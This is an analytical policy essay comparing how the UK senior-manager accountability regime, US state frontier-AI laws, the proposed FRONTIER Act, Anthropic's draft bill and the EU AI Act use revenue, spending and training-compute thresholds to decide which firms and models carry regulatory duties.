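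Those three cases concerned what the executives themselves did or failed to disclose. Only the fourth was about supervising part of a business. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 for failing to oversee a supplier before a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

Supporters of the regime can argue that there are few penalties because managers now behave better. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of surveyed firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2025) reports that respondents to a later discussion paper generally agreed the regime was meeting its objectives. Firms usually have reason to complain about a costly rule, which makes their support more credible. But they were judging their own conduct, and other reforms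 after the crisis, such as rules on bankers' bonuses, could also have improved behaviour.

Firms have continued to break the rules, so better behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. The FCA fined Starling Bank £29 million in 2024 and Monzo £21 million in 2025 for weak controls against financial crime, in years when the regime already applied to both. Each bank had to make a senior manager responsible for those controls, but the FCA announced no penalty against a manager alongside either fine.

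The burden of proof probably explains part of this. A 2013 law would have required senior managers at banks to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began. Regulators must now prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps. A statement of responsibilities helps them show who was in charge, but not whether that person's steps were reasonable. A manager with a record of meetings and warnings can be hard to fault even if the controls failed.

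Regulators may also do much of their work before a manager takes up a post. In the 2024/25 financial year, the FCA approved 5,264 applications for senior roles and the PRA approved 1,130, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Flash SMCR+ View* (2025). When a regulator raises doubts about a weak candidate, the firm can withdraw the application without the public knowing. The approval figures don't show how often this happens, only that regulators have far more opportunities to block an appointment than to punish a manager.

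### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Treasury and both regulators consulted on changes in July 2025, aiming to halve the regime's burden. The regulators published final rules for the first phase in April 2026. Firms may now submit updated statements and maps once every six months instead of after each change. When a senior manager is unexpectedly absent, a firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, who can do the job until the regulator decides. Previously, the firm had to obtain approval within 12 weeks.

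The FCA first raised the enhanced thresholds on 10 July 2026, by about 30%, to make up for inflation. It expected 20 to 30 firms, about one in twenty, to leave the tier. It will now raise the same three thresholds every five years in line with consumer prices, and it will never lower them. Some respondents wanted the threshold for fund managers to follow asset prices instead. If markets rise faster than consumer prices, a fund manager can enter the enhanced tier without gaining new clients. Others wanted criteria based on risk and complexity. The FCA kept financial criteria and a single index because they were simple and clear.

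Larger changes needed new legislation because Parliament had put much of the regime's detail into statute when confidence in regulators was low. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded that several of these requirements added paperwork without improving conduct, and the government introduced a bill in May 2026 to remove them. On 22 October the regulators proposed how they would use their new freedom, in a consultation that closes in January 2027. They expect to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and put them into effect about six months later.

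The proposals would abolish annual certification. Firms would still have to check that staff are honest and competent when hiring them and whenever there is reason to check again. Some respondents to the Treasury had warned that standards could become less consistent without the statutory duty, particularly at smaller firms.

At banks, insurers and enhanced firms, some roles would no longer need approval in advance. The firm would vet the candidate and notify the regulator. These roles include the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee, who are both supposed to challenge the chief executive. The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Appointees would have the same personal duties as before. But if regulators exert most of their influence before an appointment, this change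 would weaken the regime more than they suggest, because a firm under a domineering chief executive would no longer need approval for the people it picks to challenge that executive.

The thresholds would rise by much more than inflation. The threshold for fund managers would have doubled in about eighteen months, from £50 billion to £100 billion, and the threshold for consumer lenders would also have doubled. Firms that left the enhanced tier would become core firms, and the FCA would expand its guidance on when it might still impose enhanced duties on them, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Whether a firm had enhanced duties would then depend more on the FCA's willingness to use its power over individual firms.

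### Naming a person and documenting a structure

The regime's costs show which parts are worth tiering. The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year on compliance and that the October proposals would cut this by about 53%, or £230 million. The largest saving, £133 million, would come from abolishing certification, an annual check on a very large number of staff that costs much more than naming a few people at the top.

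A map of senior managers' responsibilities takes more work to produce as the number of managers grows, but it also becomes more useful. At a firm with one senior manager, the regulator already knows whom to hold responsible, so a map would add almost nothing. With three managers, there are three pairs whose responsibilities might overlap or leave a gap, and with fifteen there are 105.

The October proposals partly follow this logic. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) explains that a firm in which one person holds all the senior roles would no longer need a statement of responsibilities or a map. Larger firms would keep their maps up to date internally and provide them on request, but would stop filing them routinely. The number of senior managers is a better indicator for this purpose than revenue or assets, since it measures what the document has to describe. If it also triggered many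 other duties, firms could easily game it by giving several jobs to one overworked executive, but this matters less when the only benefit is reduced paperwork.

A regime can therefore require every firm to name a responsible person but require full documentation only from firms with complicated management. Naming someone does little good if that person lacks the authority or staff to act. A small firm could appoint a junior employee to take the blame, so the FCA expects firms to give each responsibility to the most senior person managing that area.

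Frontier AI laws have made little use of personal accountability rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to make senior personnel responsible for compliance with their safety plans. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had a similar clause. Later amendments brought the Act closer to a law California had since adopted, which requires large frontier developers to describe their internal governance but not to name a responsible officer. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should assign responsibility for managing serious risks at every level of the organisation.

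A developer with thirty employees could state in one sentence who decides whether to release a model. Lawmakers could require that statement from every developer above a compute threshold, whatever its revenue, and require a map of responsibilities only from those with many senior managers.

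## Revenue and compute thresholds in US frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois already use bright-line thresholds for both compute and revenue. A developer is covered by these states' laws if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It owes the full set of duties if it and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Earlier versions used a model's training cost, and some federal proposals would use a developer's research spending. The choice of measure matters most for a well-funded laboratory that has built an advanced model but has little revenue.

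### From training cost to company revenue

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting partly that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models.

At first, the cost test would have excluded almost no models above the compute threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, which is enough to meet the test. But if the price of computing halved, the same training would cost about $69 million, and the law would no longer cover the model even though it was just as capable.

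After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a narrower bill on their report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that July, the new bill at first had only a compute threshold. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

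By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents. The bill also no longer required annual outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The September version, which Newsom signed, also added a shorter list of duties for developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold, who would have had no duties under the July version. A developer with $300 million in revenue was therefore exempt from most of the July duties, while one with $50 million was covered again.

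The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no revenue test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It also counted models made by distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A startup that distilled one model for $6 million would have been exempt because it would not have spent $100 million in total. The distillation test therefore mainly added cheaper models from developers that the Act already covered.

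An amendment in March 2026 dropped the cost and distillation tests and adopted California's two thresholds. Summaries that still mention $100 million in computing costs describe the earlier version. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds and also requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028, two years before California's would have begun.

Utah's HB 286 had the same two thresholds and passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

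### What each tier owes

The table follows California's law and adds the main differences in New York and Illinois. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

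| Subject | Every frontier developer | Only a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Risk planning | No duty | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York | No extra duty |
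| Models in internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Do not mislead the public about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead the public about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against them | Provide an anonymous way to report concerns |
| Registration | No duty | File a disclosure statement in New York |
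| Outside audit | No duty | Every year from 2028 in Illinois |

The revenue threshold determines whether a developer needs a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. California sets no minimum standard for that plan, whereas the Federal Reserve tells large banks how often their risk committees must meet and who may chair them. The state requires a large developer to explain how it assesses risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how its internal governance works, and then to follow its plan. A developer with a vague plan could therefore comply more easily than one that made specific promises. Illinois's audit requirement should make it harder for developers to ignore their plans.

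### How the thresholds count compute and revenue

The California Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer as training compute. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model above the threshold. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main run, which would leave this model outside the law.

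The law usually doesn't cover a company that adapts someone else's model. If a startup uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 3 × 10^26, the finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the startup is not a frontier developer because it must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Because intended compute counts, a developer can come under the law as soon as it starts training.

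The revenue test counts a company's gross revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. It also includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with $10 million in sales would be a large frontier developer if it belonged to a retailer with $50 billion in sales. The revenue of an investor with a small stake would normally not count, because the investor doesn't control the laboratory.

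Using the previous calendar year's revenue makes the test simple but slow. A developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. This delay is shorter than the one caused by the EU's four-year average for small banks, but a developer can train several new models in a year.

### Three hypothetical developers

A laboratory that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year passes both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states.

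A research laboratory also trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion a year on research, but earns only $40 million. It counts as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a risk framework or an audit in Illinois. At the computing prices assumed earlier, its training cost about $417 million. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered it fully because their thresholds depended on training cost rather than revenue.

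None of the three laws would apply to a software company that earns $5 billion a year and trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, because revenue matters only if the company first passes the compute threshold.

### How many models and companies are above the line

When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, no publicly known model had clearly passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train AI models, estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The claim that no model has passed the threshold, which still appears in some descriptions of it, is therefore out of date. Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, so any count of models above the threshold depends on estimates like Epoch's.

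Epoch forecast in 2025 that there would be about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate would imply about 21 by 2027. The number of companies developing them should grow more slowly, since each tends to release several models.

For now, few companies pass the compute threshold. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored a federal bill with the same threshold, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These are most likely Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. With their affiliates, all five probably pass the $500 million revenue threshold too, so the lighter tier may be almost empty. If so, it will mainly affect new laboratories that raise a lot of money before they have many customers.

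### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal with size tiers is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. A June discussion draft used the states' $500 million revenue threshold and would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The July bill instead measures revenue and spending together. The table combines the bill's definitions with the duties listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

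| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework, register, and have an annual outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

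All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. It recalculates its position on the first day of each month, so it can move up sooner than under the state laws. Once the Act had been in force for a year, it would have 90 days to publish its framework.

The research laboratory would be large under this bill if it had kept up the same revenue and spending for three years, earning $120 million and spending $6 billion in total. If it had only just started selling its model and had earned $40 million in total, it would miss the $50 million revenue test and stay in the lowest tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would also stay there. The revenue test exempts non-commercial research, but here it would also exempt one of the best-funded developers in the country from having a risk framework.

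The Secretary of Commerce could use emergency powers to suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary might learn of a risk later if the developer is small, because only very large developers would have an outside organisation that must report imminent risks within 72 hours.

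The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and consider, among other things, improvements in algorithms. If a better method let developers build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could lower the compute threshold in response.

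As introduced, the Act would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk reports, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal law would then set a minimum that states could exceed.

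*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The reported changes don't concern the size tiers. Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her party won majorities in both chambers in November, so she may need fewer Republican votes in the next Congress.

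### Anthropic's draft and David Sacks's objection

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also proposed size thresholds. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, suggested exempting developers below about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. A framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

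Because the framework joins its criteria with "or", it would cover the research laboratory for its spending alone, even if the laboratory earned nothing. The lower compute threshold would also bring in the software company if enough of its revenue came from AI. The table compares the results, assuming that each developer's figures stay the same for three years and all its revenue comes from AI.

| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's framework |
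|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 3 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion revenue | Large | Large if it spent $1 billion on AI development, very large if it spent $10 billion | Covered |
| Research laboratory: 3 × 10^26 operations, $40 million revenue, $2 billion research spending | Lower tier | Large | Covered |
| Software company: 6 × 10^25 operations, $5 billion revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

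In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill based on this framework. In October David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He objected to the draft's reported threshold of 10^25 operations. On 30 November he argued that this was about a hundredth of the figure for leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

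He is right that many more models pass the lower threshold. Epoch had already counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so more startups will be able to reach the threshold. At $2 an hour for the same chip, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million.

But under the June framework, a startup that spent $14 million on training would be exempt unless it had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. Sacks's warning is therefore much stronger if the draft bill dropped those financial tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the tests to the framework but does not state whether the draft kept them. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in revenue, but the magazine replied that a few promising startups might reach that threshold, given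 that a competitive model now costs billions to build.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules because they would apply to it and its main competitors. David Sacks accuses it of seeking rules that only it can easily follow, a strategy he calls "regulatory capture" (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). High financial thresholds weaken this accusation because they would exempt most small competitors. The accusation would be stronger if the rules used only a low compute threshold.

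A regulated company can also benefit from limits on the government's power over it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026)). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's approval, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue the order and the developer could challenge it afterwards.

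The draft sets a high bar for blocking a model, but it would still require covered developers to test models and report on them. Mother Jones therefore goes too far in inferring that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. The bar does favour Anthropic, though, because the company would be harder to stop in an emergency.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticised it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would change the wording on state laws to make clearer that states could still set standards for outside evaluators and require developers to be able to shut down their models. The blogger thezvi quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*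 and argues that it misses the main problem, that Anthropic offered such a weak federal standard in exchange for overriding state laws.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has a plan based on charters, which are permissions to operate that a government can make conditional or withdraw. American banks of every size need a charter. Unless a charter system for AI covered all developers, it would need an indicator to decide which ones had to apply. Mistakes would also matter more than under a reporting law, because a developer without a charter could lose the right to operate.

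### California's yearly review

Any fixed threshold will eventually need changing, but LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned California's expert group that legislators tend to leave out a way to update thresholds unless someone argues for one.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general redefine a large developer by regulation. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to review three definitions every year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must take five factors into account:

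- Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition as far as this fits the purposes of California's law.
- The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
- Whether a developer can tell before it trains or releases a model that the law will cover it.
- How simple it is to determine who is covered.
- Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

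The last three factors favour the present indicators over tests of dangerous capabilities, which a developer can run only after at least some training. Revenue is the simplest to determine, and outsiders can check it for listed companies, but they can only estimate most developers' compute. Research spending would be harder still to verify, because a company has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. But the research laboratory with $2 billion a year to spend is clearly well resourced, and one of the review's stated aims is for "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced developers. Adding research spending as an alternative to revenue, as Anthropic's framework does, would fit that aim.

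The review is also meant to keep the other two definitions at the frontier of AI development, which could justify raising the 10^26 threshold as leading models use more compute. A developer that stayed at 3 × 10^26 might then fall outside the law because its competitors had used more compute, although its model would be as dangerous as before.

The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the first factor would give the department a reason to recommend the federal combination of revenue and spending. The department can only make recommendations, so California's thresholds will stay the same until the legislature changes them.

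## The EU AI Act's compute presumption and power to designate

The US state laws base duties on both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue. The EU AI Act bases them only on the model, so a company with an advanced enough model has the full duties even if it earns almost nothing. The Act's compute threshold is also ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and it works as a presumption, like the thresholds for large platforms in the Digital Markets Act. A developer above it can argue that its model should not count, and the European Commission can designate models below it.

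### What counts as systemic risk

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to providers, meaning anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A provider can be a company, a public body or an individual, based anywhere in the world.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 operations.

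Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, though some open-source models are exempt. If a model carries "systemic risk", this exemption does not apply. Its provider must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

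In banking, systemic importance concerns the damage a firm's failure would do. Under the AI Act, a model can pose systemic risk even if its developer is financially sound, for example because the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of July 2026, the AI Act classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

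### The criteria for designation

The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when making that decision. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first four, and the Commission gives capability evaluations and user numbers as further examples.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The model |
| Quality or size of the training data | The model |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took | The model |
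| Types of input and output, such as text and images | The model |
| Results of capability tests, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use | The model |
| Impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Its reach |
| Number of registered end users | Its reach |

No criterion refers to the developer's revenue, assets or staff. The two measures of reach come closest, since a model with many users usually earns money. They undercount the users of a model whose developer publishes its parameters, because people can download it and run it on their own computers without registering.

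### From notification to reassessment

Suppose a developer with $50 million in annual revenue plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sell it in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before training starts, because they reserve computing power in advance. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

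The developer can include arguments that its model does not carry systemic risk. It could point out that Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about seventeen times the figure for its own model. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and its actual or likely results on capability tests. If those results are far below the leading models', the developer has a good case. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a standard ByteDance failed to meet under the Digital Markets Act.

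The Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a model's risk and will not accept the argument that they make the model harmless. A developer whose model refuses dangerous requests therefore still has to keep checking that the refusals work. This is sensible, because users sometimes find ways around safeguards.

Submitting arguments does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first show the developer a draft decision and let the developer respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

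The meaning of "most advanced" also changes as the leading models improve. A developer could win its case just because competitors have built stronger models. California's yearly review could create the same problem.

A very capable model trained with less than 10^25 operations normally comes under the extra rules only if the Commission designates it. The Commission could adopt other tests that trigger notification, such as benchmark scores, but its guidelines mention only compute and certain modified models. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can raise a case officials have overlooked, but the Commission may still decline to act, as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council has done for years.

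The duties for a designated model begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. The AI Act requires the Commission to use this power when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, such as when better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. Unlike US officials under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

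### How to count compute

The Act's recitals count all computing meant to improve a model before its release. This covers the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model produces. California's definition includes fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data.

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total, one based on the hardware and one on the design of the model. Under the first, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take about 87 days to reach 3 × 10^25. For a typical language model, the second method uses a standard approximation:

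Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens also comes to 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

The Commission treats everything the provider does after the main training run starts as work on the same model. As in California, later training can push a model over the threshold, so a provider whose model starts below it has to keep counting compute, even after release.

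According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller or more efficient variant still counts as general-purpose, and so falls under the general-purpose rules, if the larger model it came from met the test.

### Modifying another company's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company that modified it has the full set of duties.

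For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 10^26. A startup that adapts the model with 5 × 10^24 operations is far below that. But most leading developers do not publish their training compute. If the startup cannot find or estimate the figure, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The startup would then become a provider with systemic-risk duties, even though its modification is the same.

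This substitute figure gives companies a good reason to estimate the original model's compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of that compute, so the figure will matter more as modifications get larger.

### Where firm size still matters

A provider's size affects some details of compliance. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The code lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", give less detail in their risk reports for each model. These firms can also ask the EU AI Office for help with evaluations, but they must still assess and reduce the risks.

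The EU generally defines a small or medium-sized firm as one with fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in turnover or up to €43 million in total assets. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in total assets. An independent laboratory with 200 staff, €40 million in turnover and €2 billion in the bank would therefore count as medium-sized. The US revenue threshold has the same flaw, because it also allows a developer with low revenue to count as small however much money it holds.

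The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended several kinds of relief to small mid-caps to soften the cliff effect for firms that outgrow the medium-sized category. Small mid-caps can now use simplified technical documentation and get priority access to a testing scheme that the AI Office may set up. But most of the relief concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain medical or hiring software. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, so a model developer benefits mainly if it also sells a high-risk system.

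The Omnibus also limited fines for small mid-caps, again without helping model developers. The maximum fine for many breaches involving AI systems is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Large firms face the higher amount, while small and medium-sized firms, and now small mid-caps, face the lower. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is always the higher amount.

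| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine for a model provider | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €45 million | €15 million | 33% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |

If the fine concerned an AI system instead, the smallest firm in the table would pay at most €1.35 million. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* mentions proportional caps for small firms but not that they exclude model providers. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine, so it would probably not take a third of a small firm's turnover for a minor breach. But a small model provider has to rely on the Commission's restraint, without the lower legal cap that applies to small sellers of AI systems.

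### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines and order a provider to withdraw a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it will first try to resolve problems through technical discussions with developers.

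The AI Office was adding 38 staff when enforcement started, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The 60-member scientific panel had already held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

On 29 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about developers' safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not established any breach, according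 to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

These requests check whether providers comply with their duties, not which models carry systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of those models, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by October. There are no reports in news coverage of the first months of a designation below the threshold, a successful rebuttal or a formal proposal to change the threshold. Rebuttals could have gone unreported, because providers send their arguments to the Commission confidentially. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell which developers have the extra duties, whereas the Financial Stability Board names the most important global banks every year.

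### A small developer in the EU and the United States

The developer with $50 million in revenue would have very different duties under the two systems. The table assumes the Commission has not accepted a rebuttal.

| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Status of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Below the compute threshold |
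| Notify the regulator about the model | Yes | No |
| Test the model and reduce its risks | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Protect the model against cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| Effect of the developer's low revenue | May simplify its reports under the code | None |

The developer is exempt in the United States because its model used too little training compute, not because the company is small. With $5 billion in revenue and the same model, it would still be exempt there and covered in the EU. If it kept its original revenue but trained the model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, it would come under the lighter tier of the state laws, because that revenue is below $500 million. Its EU duties would stay the same, but the presumption would be harder to rebut.

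Complying with the EU rules can be expensive for a small developer. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 10% of this developer's revenue. That looks more manageable next to the cost of training the model, which would be roughly $42 million at $2 an hour for each chip.

If the model were well behind the leading models, a successful rebuttal would remove most of this cost. If the developer had instead found an efficient way to match those models, its rebuttal should fail, and it would have the same duties as a much larger competitor with an equally capable model.

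## Capable developers below the thresholds

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the developer of a dangerous model can escape the strictest duties if it used a great deal of compute but sold very little, if it grew so fast that last year's revenue is out of date, or if it built the model with less than 10^26 operations. It can also escape them if it is based in a country where an American state has little power to enforce its laws.

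The table lists real companies that have been in or near one of these positions. The funding and revenue figures come from company statements and press reports. Few developers publish their training compute, so those entries are estimated or left blank.

| Developer | Funding | Revenue | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, early 2025 | About $3 billion raised | Nothing on sale | Unknown |
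| xAI, early 2025 | About $12 billion raised | About $500 million expected for 2025 | Above 10^26 for Grok 3, on Epoch AI's estimate |
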